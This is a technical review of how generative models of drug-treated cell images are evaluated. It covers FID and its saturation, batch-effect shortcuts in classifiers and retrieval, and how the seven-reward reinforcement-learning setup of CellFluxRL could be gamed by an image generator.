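In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. Suppose one image has a classifier probability of 0.60 and its nucleus lies entirely inside the cell, for a containment score of 1. Another has a probability of 0.95, but 30% of its nucleus lies outside the cell, for a containment score of 0.70. With equal weights the totals are 1.60 and 1.65, so the anatomically impossible image scores higher. Tripling the weight on containment reverses the order, to 3.60 against 3.05, but it also lets good containment offset a larger failure in drug response. Requiring at least 95% of the nucleus to lie inside the cell would reject the impossible image whatever its other scores.

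Equally weighted criteria affect the total reward unequally because their ranges differ. Bringing a nucleus from three standard deviations off target to two raises a squared-deviation reward from $-9$ to $-4$, a gain of 5, while a classifier's probability can change by at most 1. The total reward could therefore rise even if the classifier's probability for the right drug effect fell from 1 to 0.

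No choice of weights can exclude an error that none of the criteria measures. Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a compression of the true objective that gives many different outputs the same score. For cell images, seven criteria reduce the 27,648 brightness values of a BBBC021 crop to seven numbers. An image could have the correct number of nuclei, with the correct sizes and positions, but have microtubules arranged in a way that is impossible in a real cell.

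Several criteria may also share a source of error. If five scores have independent errors of equal variance, the error in their average has one fifth of the variance of a single score's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all five scores depend on the same segmentation masks, the fraction is three fifths. Adding more scores from the same masks, with the same correlation, cannot reduce it below one half.

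## Tests of image-similarity scores

Yang and colleagues' example shows that FID can give the wrong model a better score, but only in a constructed case. The most detailed evidence on trained models comes from Jones and colleagues, although they set out to improve the models rather than to test the scores.

### The model closest to real images

Jones and colleagues worked mainly on RxRx1, a dataset of cells with single genes silenced. They varied five parts of a flow-matching model: how it receives the perturbation's name, where the flow starts, the path it follows, how training pairs the images, and the network itself. They scored every version on the same 2,942 held-out images. A model that started from control images, as CellFlux does, reached an FID of 29.5. The same type of network starting from noise reached 9.90, and a much larger one reached 9.07. Extra compute explains only part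 of this gain, because a version that started from noise and was trained with half of CellFlux's compute still reached 12.3.

Small differences in image processing can distort comparisons between papers, so Jones and colleagues also rescored the images that the CellFlux team released. They obtained 33.01 on RxRx1 and 18.5 on BBBC021, close to the published 33.0 and 18.7. The table compares the models' scores with the real-data scores and includes CellFluxV2, the 2026 successor to CellFlux.

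| Model | FID, BBBC021 | KID × 1,000, BBBC021 | FID, RxRx1 | KID × 1,000, RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CellFlux | 18.7 | 16.2 | 33.0 | 23.8 |
| CellFluxV2 | 7.90 | 2.30 | 19.0 | 9.30 |
| Final noise-start model | 4.03 | 0.31 | 9.07 | 0.84 |
| Real images | 3.73 | 0.01 | 8.11 | −0.08 |

(A KID estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.) On JUMP, the final model's FID is also within one point of the real images' score of 2.30. Jones and colleagues conclude that FID is close to saturation on all three benchmarks, which makes it of little use for ranking better models.

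Jones and colleagues used the same held-out images to guide the design and to compute its final score on RxRx1, so that result involves some selection. They then retrained the same design on BBBC021 and JUMP without a new search and got equally strong results, so selection probably explains little of the improvement.

### Lost channels and other encoders

FID depends on how researchers reduce the images to the three channels that Inception-v3 accepts. For JUMP, Jones and colleagues keep only the first three of the five channels, so a model could leave the last two blank without changing its FID.

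The conversion for RxRx1 uses all six channels, but it can still hide errors because errors in different channels can cancel out. The DNA stain contributes only to blue, and the stain for the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes in the cytoplasm, contributes only to green. The RNA stain contributes to both at half strength. If a generated pixel is too bright by 1 unit in the RNA channel and too dim by 0.5 in each of the DNA and endoplasmic reticulum channels, the net error in both green and blue is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The converted pixel is then correct even though three of its six channels are wrong.

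Jones and colleagues repeated the Fréchet calculation with two other encoders (networks that turn images into features). DINOv2 is a newer network trained on unlabeled images. OpenPhenom was trained on microscopy images and accepts every channel. Relative to the real-data score, the gap between the best model and real images was wider with both encoders than with Inception, and DINOv2 separated the models more clearly. The table gives distances on RxRx1 as multiples of the real-data score for the same encoder.

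| Model | Inception (FID) | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from control images | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| Starts from noise | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Starts from noise, larger network | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The order of the models is the same in both columns. Jones, replying to a reader on the blog of Valence Labs, the company behind the study, reported that the company's own microscopy encoders had also ranked early models in the same order as Inception. Smaller differences are less consistent between the two scores. With the smaller noise-start network, moderate guidance towards the named perturbation improved the DINOv2 distance from 51.0 to 49.3 but worsened FID from 9.90 to 10.2.

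An encoder trained on cells is not necessarily a better measure of biology. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (Treis, Moshkov and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv3, OpenPhenom and SubCell, another microscopy encoder, after training each further to recognise perturbations. On ordinary RxRx1 crops, OpenPhenom ranked last at recognising a perturbation in a new batch but first at predicting CellProfiler measurements. The team also blacked out everything outside the central cell. On RxRx1, the encoders then kept only 33–51% of their score for matching wells that had received the same perturbation. On JUMP they kept 82–102%, which the team attributes partly to that dataset's randomised plate layouts.

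Some of the features that identify a perturbation therefore come from the background, so a generator could lower a distance based on them by copying the background. Treis and colleagues also found that the features predicted brightness and texture fairly well but shape poorly, so a distance based on them might miss a misshapen nucleus.

### Six measurements of the nucleus

CellProfiler measurements show more directly where the remaining errors lie. Jones and colleagues measured only the nucleus, because the crops often cut off the rest of the cell. They thresholded the DNA channel and took the bright region at the centre of each crop as the nucleus. Then they compared real and generated images on six features:

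- area
- solidity, which falls when the outline has dents
- mean brightness
- the fraction of the DNA stain in the innermost of four rings
- contrast and entropy, two measures of texture.

Nuclear size and shape in the generated images were indistinguishable from those of real cells, and the radial distribution of the stain also matched well. Texture did not match on BBBC021 or RxRx1. Jones and colleagues do not determine the cause, which may be that the model cannot resolve such fine detail or that brightness was rounded to a limited number of levels.

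The generated images thus had a measurable error even though their FID on BBBC021 was only 8% above the real-data score. Texture can also matter biologically. Aurora kinase inhibitors, one of the drug classes in BBBC021, make DNA packing in the nucleus less uniform.

The matching features are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Jones and colleagues plotted each feature separately and pooled all the perturbations in a dataset. The plots would look the same if a model swapped the nuclei of cells treated with two different drugs, or paired the right sizes with the wrong brightness levels.

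### A model that ignores the drug

The strongest evidence about FID and drug response comes from the BBBC021 test on eight compounds absent from training. Jones and colleagues included a version of their model that received no information about the drug. They had hidden the perturbation label 15% of the time during training, so the model had also learned to generate cell images without it. In this test they hid the label every time, so for every drug the model sampled from the general mixture of treated and untreated cells in its training data.

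They compared this drug-blind version with two that received the compound's chemical structure. One used Morgan fingerprints, which list the small chemical fragments in a molecule. The other used MolGPS, a large network trained to represent molecules.

| Model | FID, seen compounds | FID, unseen compounds | KID × 1,000, unseen compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhenDiff | 49.5 | 67.7 | 34.5 |
| IMPA | 33.7 | 44.5 | 30.7 |
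| CellFlux | 18.7 | 42.0 | 13.1 |
| CellFluxV2 | 7.90 | 19.2 | 8.00 |
| Noise-start, drug-blind | 4.63 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| Noise-start, Morgan fingerprints | 4.16 | 19.9 | 12.0 |
| Noise-start, MolGPS | 4.12 | 18.5 | 9.94 |

(The seen and unseen columns use different numbers of images, so their values are not comparable with each other.)

On unseen compounds, the drug-blind version has a better (lower) FID than every earlier model except CellFluxV2. Its FID is little more than half that of CellFlux, which receives the drug's structure. Jones and colleagues suggest that the greater realism of its images outweighed the missing drug information. They describe the KID result in the same way, but in their table CellFlux scores slightly better, 13.1 against 13.5.

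The drug-blind model would be useless for choosing between the eight compounds, because its predictions for all of them come from the same mixture of cells. It does not distinguish docetaxel, which stabilises microtubules, from cytochalasin D, which disrupts actin. A good FID on unseen compounds is therefore no evidence that a model has predicted their effects. When two models differ in general realism, their FIDs cannot show which one better predicts the drug's effects.

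A fairer comparison uses the same model and changes only the drug information it receives. Adding Morgan fingerprints lowers FID on unseen compounds by 2.8 points, and adding MolGPS lowers it by 4.2. Jones and colleagues infer that fingerprints may provide little information about a drug's effect and that the main need is better molecular representations. FID may also improve little when a model generates the right drug response. On seen compounds, where the model had trained on images of each drug's effects, adding drug information improved FID only from 4.63 to 4.03. Those test images contain a mix of drugs similar to the training set, so a model without drug information can reproduce the pooled population quite well.

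Computing the kernel distance (KID) with DINOv2 features does not solve this problem. On seen compounds, the drug-blind version scored slightly better than the version given the drug's label (0.58 versus 0.63, where lower is better). On unseen compounds, the drug-blind version also scored better than the fingerprint version (5.76 versus 6.07).

The *CellFlow* preprint reports that removing the drug condition from CellFlux raised its FID from 18.7 to 45.0. Lack of information about the drug cannot by itself explain a score of 45.0, because the drug-blind model of Jones and colleagues scored 4.63 on the same test split. Most of the increase must come from a more general failure to reproduce the population of cells.

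The same preprint shows that FID is also sensitive to batch effects. CellFlux's FID worsened by 5.0 points when it started from control images of a different batch, compared with 0.6 points for the noise-start model without the drug's label. These are different models, but the figures suggest that overall FID can depend more on staining and lighting than on which drug the cells received.

### Scores for one drug at a time

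Conditional FID scores each drug separately, so it should penalise a model that produces the same output for every drug, but each score is computed from few images. The RxRx1 test set has 2,942 images for 100 perturbations, or about 29 each. FID needs the covariance of 2,048 features, but 29 images can show variation in at most 28 independent directions. Two small samples of real cells will usually vary in different directions, so the FID between them will be large even when they come from the same population.

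Conditional FID barely separates some models on RxRx1, possibly because the number of images is limited. CellFlux scores 163.5 and IMPA 164.8, although their overall FIDs are 33.0 and 41.6. The *CellFlow* preprint gives the same explanation for the small difference. The comparison is more informative on BBBC021, which has about 300 test images per seen compound. CellFlux's conditional FID there is 56.8, and IMPA's is 76.5.

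A Fréchet distance can reflect drug effects if there are enough images. *Cell painting transfer increases screening hit rate* uses FID between real images of two treatments to measure how similar their effects are. The images show cells stained with Cell Painting, the method that RxRx1 and JUMP also use.

In *Compressing Biology*, Cropsal and Mercado (2025) tested whether Inception features can distinguish treated wells from untreated ones. They used about 66,000 Cell Painting images covering 307 treatments, including the untreated control. For one cell line after 24 hours, Inception features distinguished 87% of treatments from controls, compared with 72% for OpenPhenom and 76% for CellProfiler. Inception outperformed OpenPhenom in every comparison across two cell lines and two time points. Cropsal and Mercado note that they used a small version of OpenPhenom and gave it one channel fewer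 than it was trained on.

Cropsal and Mercado conclude that FID is a practical and reliable metric for developing models. Their result shows that Inception features contain information about perturbations, even though the network was trained on everyday photographs. But they combined the features over a whole well and corrected them against control wells on the same plate. FID makes no such correction, so drug effects can remain a small part of the distance.

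Cropsal and Mercado also got a score above the real-data value when they compressed real images with an autoencoder and reconstructed them. In the same condition, the share of perturbations that Inception distinguished rose from 87% to 91%. Reconstruction cannot add information about a drug, so an image can evidently become easier to tell apart from controls without becoming more faithful to the cell. They suggest that reconstruction may have removed noise.

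### Damaging real images to calibrate FID

FID has no natural scale, so early users had to decide what counted as a good value for cells. In *Revealing invisible cell phenotypes with conditional generative modeling*, Lamiable, Champetier and colleagues (2023) corrupted cell images step by step and used the resulting FIDs to find the point beyond which the score no longer indicated good images. They also used FID to decide when to stop training their generators, ending once it stopped improving. Jones and colleagues instead use the real-data score as their reference, which estimates the value for a perfect model.

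A corruption test measures sensitivity to visible faults. Swapped drug responses, as in the example by Yang and colleagues, would leave overall FID unchanged.

Another experiment by Lamiable and colleagues shows that generated images can have a good FID while missing much of the natural variation. Nocodazole scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure that packages proteins, into small stacks. The team measured average spot size in 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated real images, then in the same numbers of generated images. The mean difference between treated and untreated images was about 76 units of area in the real set and 93 in the generated set. Dividing by the standard deviation gave effect sizes of 0.40 and 1.08. The standard deviations were therefore about 188 and 86, so spot size varied less than half as much in the generated images as in the real ones.

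Both sets of images lead to the same conclusion about whether nocodazole has an effect, but the generated images would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how consistently cells respond. Lamiable and colleagues described the FIDs for all their assays as particularly low compared with values for natural photographs. This is a weak standard because cell images differ from one another much less than photographs do.

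### Differences between channels and cell lines

Raw FIDs for different channels are not comparable either. In *MorphGen*, Demirel, Fumero and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on all four cell lines in the full RxRx1 dataset and scored each of the six image channels separately. They also reported a relative FID, which divides the model's FID by the FID between two separate sets of real images. A value of 1 means that the generated images are as close to real images as the two real sets are to each other.

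| Channel | FID | Relative FID |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 27.6 | 1.69 |
| Nucleolus | 43.6 | 1.49 |
| Endoplasmic reticulum | 48.1 | 1.77 |
| Cytoplasm | 49.6 | 1.61 |
| Actin | 57.6 | 1.56 |
| Mitochondria | 59.0 | 1.56 |

The nucleus has by far the best raw FID but the second-worst relative FID. Images of nuclei are fairly similar to one another, so two sets of real images are only about 16 points apart, compared with about 38 for mitochondria. A developer who looked only at raw FID would probably try to improve the mitochondria, although the nucleus scores worse relative to real images.

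Results also vary between cell lines. Relative FID was 1.14 for HUVEC, a line of blood-vessel cells, and 1.53 for HEPG2, a liver cancer line. For HUVEC alone, the model's raw FID was 50.2 when Demirel and colleagues scored each perturbation separately and 28.7 when they sampled across perturbations. Many of the separate sets had too few real images, so the team added flipped and rotated copies. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) compares models only within a test set, because the values of several metrics differ between sets.

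### What the small crop leaves out

Jones and colleagues warn that the small crops used to compute most of these scores probably don't show how many cells survive or how they are arranged.

The standard test uses equal numbers of generated and real images for each perturbation, so the model never has to predict how many cells survive a drug, which could be the drug's most important effect. An RxRx1 well holds roughly 750 cells. If a drug kills 90% of them and the dead cells wash away, the 75 survivors still give crops with a nucleus in the middle, and some may look healthy. Emptier surroundings at the edges of a crop only partly show the cell loss.

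Larger images preserve more of this information. Lamiable and colleagues generated fields with several cells, and their images of highly toxic treatments contained fewer cells, as expected. In real images from 50 conditions, they confirmed that the share of empty background was related to toxicity. Demirel and colleagues generated 512×512-pixel images with all six channels and argue that the small crops also suppress detail inside the cell.

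Larger fields would still not make FID a measure of drug response. They include more background, and Treis and colleagues found that a perturbation can be identified from the background for reasons that have little to do with the cell's shape or structure.

### What FID still detects

In the same reply on the Valence Labs blog, Jones called FID and KID "deeply flawed" but good enough to measure the fidelity of generated images. In Jones's view, every metric reflects both whether the images look like real cells and whether they show the effect of the perturbation, so making the images more realistic makes it easier to study whether they show that effect, because poor image quality no longer obscures it. Jones also acknowledged that the study had concentrated on improving these metrics rather than on "true biological validation".

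FID is useful for finding gross failures. PhenDiff's images, which the *CellFlow* preprint describes as blurry and lacking detail, have an FID of 49.5 on BBBC021, more than thirteen times the real-data score. A score that high is enough to reject a model without analyzing how well it captures drug response.

FID can also detect a severe loss of diversity. Suppose generated features have the correct means, but all their standard deviations shrink to a fraction $s$ of the real values. The formula then becomes

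$$\mathrm{FID} = (1-s)^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(C_r),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(C_r)$ is the total variance of the real features. If every image is identical, $s=0$ and FID equals the whole of that variance. At $s=0.5$ it is a quarter of it, but at $s=0.9$ it is only 1%. A modest narrowing of the population is therefore easy to miss.

KID seems less suited to this purpose. Jones and colleagues observed that it tends to favour realistic images at the expense of diversity. In one experiment, they used their trained model to convert control images to noise and generated treated cells from that noise. The small number of control images limited the variety of the results. FID worsened from 9.90 to 13.4, while KID improved from 1.52 to 1.14. Adding noise to control images during CellFlux's training had the reverse effect, improving FID from 31.9 to 18.7 but worsening KID from 12.4 to 16.2. In both cases, a developer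 who selected models by KID alone would have made the opposite choice from one who used FID.

A rising FID can thus be an early warning during reward training, and Wu and colleagues saw FID rise when they trained CellFlux on biological rewards. FID alone does not show whether the images have lost variety, changed in texture or moved away from the real average. Coverage helps separate these possibilities. *Prediction of cellular morphology changes under perturbations with a transcriptome-guided diffusion model* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used it alongside FID to compare models on genetic perturbations. MorphNet, an older model in the comparison, produced some reasonable-looking images but had almost zero coverage because its images lacked variety.

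## Tests of classifier and retrieval accuracy

A drug-blind model can get a good FID, so researchers also use classification and retrieval to measure directly whether a generated image shows the effect of the requested drug.

### How the tests work

Mode-of-action (MoA) accuracy, the standard classification test for BBBC021, measures how often a classifier trained on real treated cells assigns generated cells to the correct class. Yang and colleagues describe the CellFlux team's classifier as a small network that takes the Inception-v3 features of a crop and chooses among 13 labels, one for each of the 12 modes of action and one for the untreated control. The test doesn't measure differences between drugs in the same class, so a model that always generated taxol-treated cells when asked for docetaxel-treated ones could still achieve perfect accuracy.

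In retrieval tests, a program ranks a gallery of real images by their distance from a generated image in feature space. A match is a real image of the exact same perturbation. Hit@10 is the share of generated images with at least one match among the ten nearest real images. Median rank is the median position of the first match, so lower is better. Mean average precision (mAP) is highest when all the matches rank ahead of all other images.

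Both tests assume that a perturbation's images are recognisable because of its biological effect. Studies of real images show that other cues can also identify a perturbation. Relying on these cues is known as shortcut learning.

### Batches as clues to the drug

Ando, McLean and Berndl (2017), in *Improving Phenotypic Measurements in High-Content Imaging Screens*, examined this problem in BBBC021. They used 103 treatments, each a compound at one concentration. For each treatment, they averaged the features of many cells, found the most similar other treatment and assigned its mode of action to the first. The usual rule excludes matches to the same compound at another concentration. They also excluded matches from the same batch.

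| Method | Accuracy, other compounds only | Accuracy, other compounds and batches only |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of hand-designed features | 83% | 58% |
| Factor analysis of hand-designed features | 94% | 77% |
| Averages, with a later feature pipeline | 90% | 85% |
| Network of Ando and colleagues | 96% | 95% |

Part of the fall in accuracy may occur because each mode of action appears in only one to three batches, so the stricter rule removes many correct matches along with the misleading ones. The rule also forced the team to drop two modes of action that each appear in only one batch.

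A second experiment avoids this ambiguity. Ando and colleagues replaced every treatment with an untreated control well from the same row of the plate. These wells contain no drug effect, so accuracy should have equalled chance (9%). The averaged features reached 23%, factor analysis 16%, and the team's own network 11%. When the team excluded same-batch matches, the averaged features fell to 5%, below the new chance level of 11%.

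This matters for generated images because CellFlux starts from a control image of the same batch. If it returned that image unchanged, the result would closely resemble one of these mock treatments, and a classifier that had learned the look of each batch might still correctly predict the mode of action more often than chance. Models that start from noise can have the same advantage. For example, Jones and colleagues give their model a label for the experiment and do not test it on unseen batches. The effect on single crops could differ from Ando and colleagues' figures, which come from averages over many cells. Running the classifier on the unchanged control images would be an easy way to measure it.

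Ando and colleagues reduced the problem by rescaling the features. They measured how untreated cells vary, shrank the directions with the most variation and enlarged those with the least. The high-variation directions carried most of the batch effect. After the team deleted them, accuracy was still above 90% with only 20–30% of the variation left. Deleting the low-variation directions instead could push accuracy well below 90%, even with more than 75% of the variation left. If Inception features behave similarly, this may help explain why the drug-blind model got such a good FID.

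### New batches and missing backgrounds

Genetic screens have the same weakness. In *RxRx1*, Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise 1,138 gene-silencing treatments in images from 51 batches. Accuracy was 91.1% when the training set included images from every batch, but 75.1% when the test images came from new batches. They also trained a small network to identify the batch from the classifier's features. It was correct 59.2% of the time, against about 2% by chance, although the classifier had not been trained to identify batches.

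Sypetkowski and colleagues penalised features that reveal the batch. This cut batch recognition to 1.8%, but accuracy on new batches fell to 71.2%. Rescaling the network's internal features separately for each batch raised accuracy to 87.1%, even though the add-on network could still identify the batch 16.4% of the time. A low batch-recognition score therefore does not show that a classifier will be accurate on new batches, which has to be tested directly.

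Encoders can also use information from outside the cell. When Treis and colleagues blacked out the background in RxRx1 images, their encoders lost at least half of their matching score. The background includes neighbouring cells, and a perturbation can change how many of those survive. To find out what the background contributes, the team added four patches to the corners of each blacked-out image, with a brightness that encoded the local cell count.

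The patches were tested on RxRx3-core, a collection of images of cells with genes knocked out. Without the background, the SubCell encoder kept 94% of its score for matching wells within the study, but only 32% when the matches had to come from other batches. The patches recovered 84% of the small loss within the study and 8% of the loss across batches. Cell density thus explains most of what the background added within the study, but little of what it added across batches.

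Treis and colleagues conclude that the background signal is specific to a batch and does not transfer, but their results only partly support this. For wells from an unseen RxRx1 batch, the best encoder ranked the right perturbation among its top ten matches 74% of the time with full crops and 32% of the time without the background. Some signal outside the cell must therefore carry over between batches. That signal may well be biological, so a classifier that uses the background is not necessarily relying on a technical artifact.

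*MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) tested a wider range of feature extractors under increasingly strict rules. Every method was worst at finding compounds with the same mode of action when the matches had to come from another laboratory. Under that rule, fewer than 5% of queries had significantly more correct matches than expected, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Hayir and colleagues also shuffled the treatment labels while preserving the batch structure. The gaps between methods stayed the same on several clustering scores from an earlier benchmark, so those gaps could not have reflected biology.

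### Comparing the best generated images with real ones

The most detailed comparison between generated and real images comes from PerturbBridge, which Yang and colleagues train to match the features of real treated cells. The table gives its results on BBBC021.

| Score | PerturbBridge | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Inception features | 72.4% | 73.6% |
| Macro-F1, Inception features | 46.9% | 69.7% |
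| Accuracy, CellProfiler features | 77.8% | 80.1% |
| Macro-F1, CellProfiler features | 73.0% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, unseen compounds, Inception features | 59.0% | 88.0% |
| Macro-F1, unseen compounds, Inception features | 47.3% | 85.0% |

On the standard test, the two accuracies differ by 1.2 points. With 5,120 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the difference could be mostly due to chance.

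Such a small gap is meaningful only within one paper, because reported accuracies vary between papers. Wu and colleagues report an accuracy of 61% for CellFlux, about ten points below the figure in the *CellFlow* preprint. They also report 53% for IMPA and 56% for PhenDiff, while in the preprint IMPA is eleven points ahead of PhenDiff.

The gap in macro-F1 is much larger than the gap in accuracy. F1 measures how well a classifier handles one class:

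$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of images the classifier correctly assigns to a class, $FP$ is the number it wrongly assigns to that class, and $FN$ is the number of images in the class that it misses. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a test set has 900 images of a common drug effect and 100 of a rare one. The classifier recognises all of model A's images of the common effect but only 5 of the rare one. For model B, it recognises 815 images of the common effect and 90 of the rare one.

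| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| F1, common effect | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1, rare effect | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Accuracy cannot distinguish the models, although model A almost never produces a recognisable rare effect. PerturbBridge could have the same fault. If the classifier failed completely on a few rare classes, macro-F1 could fall by more than 20 points with little change in accuracy.

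The way Yang and colleagues calculate macro-F1 suggests a less serious explanation. They average over every class that appears in the true labels or the predictions. The classifier has 13 possible labels, but the test set contains only 9. If the classifier assigns even one image to an absent class, that class enters the average with an F1 of zero.

In the example, if model B gave one of its misclassified common images a third label that no test image has, accuracy would stay at 90.5%, but macro-F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.53.

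If the classifier assigned each of the four absent labels at least once to PerturbBridge's images and none of them to the real images, averaging over only the 9 classes in the test set would raise PerturbBridge's score to 46.9 × 13/9 = 67.7%, close to the 69.7% of real images. The CellProfiler classifier uses the same averaging rule and has a gap of only 3.3 points, which is also evidence against a widespread failure on rare classes. Separate F1 scores for the nine classes would show whether such a failure occurred.

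The results for unseen compounds are clearer. The classifier misclassifies 41% of PerturbBridge's images and 12% of the real ones. Real images of these eight compounds are easier to classify than those in the standard test, perhaps because the drugs have stronger or more distinctive effects. The generated images are harder to classify, even though each compound shares its mode of action with a drug in the training set. A near-perfect score on familiar drugs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

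Batch effects may partly explain even the 88% for real images. One of the eight compounds, simvastatin, lowers cholesterol, and Ando and colleagues found that all the cholesterol-lowering treatments in BBBC021 belong to a single batch. The classifier therefore learned this class from the same batch as its simvastatin test images.

### Retrieval on JUMP

On JUMP, Yang and colleagues used 9,077 single-cell images as queries and ranked real cells by their DINOv2 features. They excluded cells from the query's own plate.

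| Score on JUMP | PerturbBridge | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 2.04% | 2.93% |
| Hit@5 | 7.27% | 7.94% |
| Hit@10 | 12.15% | 12.14% |
| Median rank (lower is better) | 74 | 77 |
| mAP | 0.97% | 1.10% |

Hit@10 is 0.01 percentage points higher for generated images, a difference of about one query out of 9,077. The standard error of each value is more than 0.3 points, so this difference is no evidence that either set is better. Real images have a clearer lead in Hit@1, with about 266 successful queries against 185. Reporting only Hit@10 and median rank would therefore make the generated images look better than they should.

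Retrieval here is also very hard for real cells, which fail to find a match in the top ten 88% of the time. How far these scores exceed chance depends on the number of perturbations in the gallery. The *CellFlow* preprint evaluated JUMP images on 100 randomly selected perturbations. If the retrieval gallery had contained 100 perturbations in equal numbers, a random ordering would have found a match in the top ten for

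$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

of queries. The median rank would have been about 69 and the mAP about 1%. Under that assumption, real images would be only slightly better than chance on Hit@10 and no better on median rank. Generated images could then match them without showing much of the perturbation's effect. With more perturbations in the gallery, the same scores would be more impressive.

Retrieval that excludes the query's plate can still return cells from other plates in the same batch. PerturbBridge, like CellFlux, starts from control images, so shared staining could help match a generated image to real cells from those plates.

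Yang and colleagues also tested retrieval on AllenCell, a set of images of labelled structures inside drug-treated cells. Each query was a profile of a whole condition, to be matched to one of two to five candidate compounds. The right compound ranked first 69.3% of the time with PerturbBridge and 76.2% with real images. This task is much easier than the one on JUMP because it uses whole-condition profiles and has few candidates. With only 24 queries, the gap between PerturbBridge and real images amounts to about two profiles.

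### Scores above the real-data score

If a classifier is clearly more accurate on generated images than on real ones, that is a warning sign, because a model can raise the score by generating too few cells that barely respond. Suppose 30% of treated cells barely respond, and the classifier recognises 20% of these and 95% of the rest. Its accuracy on real images is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 72.5%. A generator that draws weak responders only 10% of the time would score 87.5%, despite misrepresenting how many cells respond.

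Errors can also cancel. If the same generator drew strong responses so poorly that the classifier recognised only 78% of them, the classifier's accuracy would be 72.2%, almost exactly the value for real images, even though the generator produced the wrong mix of cells and showed the drug's effect poorly.

Comparing the classifier's mistakes on real and generated images would expose some of these cases. If the generator is faithful, the classifier should confuse the same classes in both sets, at similar rates. For example, most of the errors that Ando and colleagues' method made involved actin disruptors.

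### Using the classifier's probability as a reward

The standard classifier mislabels about 26% of real test images, and so gives their correct labels probabilities below 0.5. If the correct label's probability is the reward, a perfect generator would receive low rewards for roughly a quarter of its images. Training would then make those images rarer, even though they show cells that could have come from the experiment.

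A better classifier would only partly solve this, because the label records which drug was in the well, and a cell that did not respond may look just like an untreated one. Ando and colleagues reached 95% accuracy because they averaged many cells before choosing a label. A reward could average the features of a group of generated cells in the same way, so that each cell would not have to look typical. But a group of identical average cells would still score well.

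Developers also need the average reward for real images, because it can be very different from the classifier's accuracy on them. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's images had an average MoA reward of 0.34, while the classifier labelled 66% of them correctly. Without the average for real images, a developer cannot know whether raising the model's reward above 0.34 would bring it closer to that average or take it past.

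A classifier may also rely on shortcuts. If it associates a drug with the staining of a particular batch, reward training can raise the score by changing the staining without changing the cell's structure. Testing the classifier on new batches before using it as a reward would reveal much of this dependence. The two BBBC021 modes of action that appear in only one batch cannot be tested this way without new experiments.

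## Training on seven biological rewards: the CellFluxRL experiment

CellFluxRL is a version of CellFlux that Wu and colleagues trained further to raise seven biological scores, including a mode-of-action (MoA) classifier's probability. They released it as a preprint in March 2026, and it later appeared at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. They use the same seven scores to train the model, choose among its images and evaluate the result. *PerturbCellRL* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this kind of training to single-cell perturbation prediction.

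CellFluxRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. Ordinary training would need a gradient, which describes how each change to the network would alter the score, but segmentation software does not supply one.

### The seven rewards

The reward for biological function is the probability that an MoA classifier gives to the correct class. For a generated image $\hat{x}$ and a drug $c$ whose known mode of action is $y_c$,

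$$r_{\text{MoA}} = p_{\text{cls}}(y_c \mid \hat{x}).$$

Two rewards concern structure. The containment reward measures how much of the nuclei lies inside the cytoplasm, using masks from Cellpose, a segmentation program. The roundness reward averages the roundness of the $N$ nuclei in the image and compares the result with real cells of the same mode of action:

$$r_{\text{round}} = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{4\pi A_i}{P_i^2} - \mu\right)^2$$

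Here $A_i$ and $P_i$ are the area and perimeter of nucleus $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of roundness for that class. The target roundness differs between classes. For example, microtubule destabilisers break nuclei into irregular fragments, so a perfectly round nucleus can lose points under one of these drugs.

The other four rewards cover the areas of the largest nucleus and largest cytoplasm, and the numbers of nuclei and cytoplasm regions. Each is a squared-deviation reward, $-(s-\mu_s)^2/\sigma_s^2$, where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation across real images of the same class. Wu and colleagues chose the largest nucleus and cytoplasm because the crops cut through cells at the edges, and these partial cells would distort an average.

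The total reward weights MoA at 5, containment at 2 and the other five at 1 each. Wu and colleagues gave MoA and containment more weight because they were harder to improve.

### How each reward could rise without better biology

Based on the formulas, a model might be able to raise each score without making the cells more realistic. The table lists one or two possible ways to do this for each reward, along with the other rewards that would counteract them. Wu and colleagues do not report seeing any of these exploits.

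| Reward | How it could rise on its own | What opposes this |
|---|---|---|
| MoA probability | Exaggerate the drug's effect, or imitate the staining of the batches that contained it | Size, count and roundness oppose exaggerated shapes; nothing opposes the staining |
| Containment | Spread the cytoplasm across the crop, or shrink the nuclei | Cytoplasm size; nucleus size |
| Roundness | Add small extra nuclei whose shapes correct the average | Nucleus count |
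| Largest nucleus | Draw one nucleus of the right size and neglect the rest | Only the classifier, if it responds to the other nuclei |
| Largest cytoplasm | Merge small cells into one region of the right size | Cytoplasm count |
| Nucleus count | Add specks that the software counts as nuclei | Roundness if they are ragged; containment if they lie outside cells |
| Cytoplasm count | Draw a false boundary through a cell | Cytoplasm size, if that cell is the largest |

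Several of these combinations are effective. For example, a model that filled the crop with cytoplasm to contain its nuclei would lose far more on cytoplasm size than it could gain on containment, because the squared size penalty has no lower limit and the containment reward cannot exceed 1.

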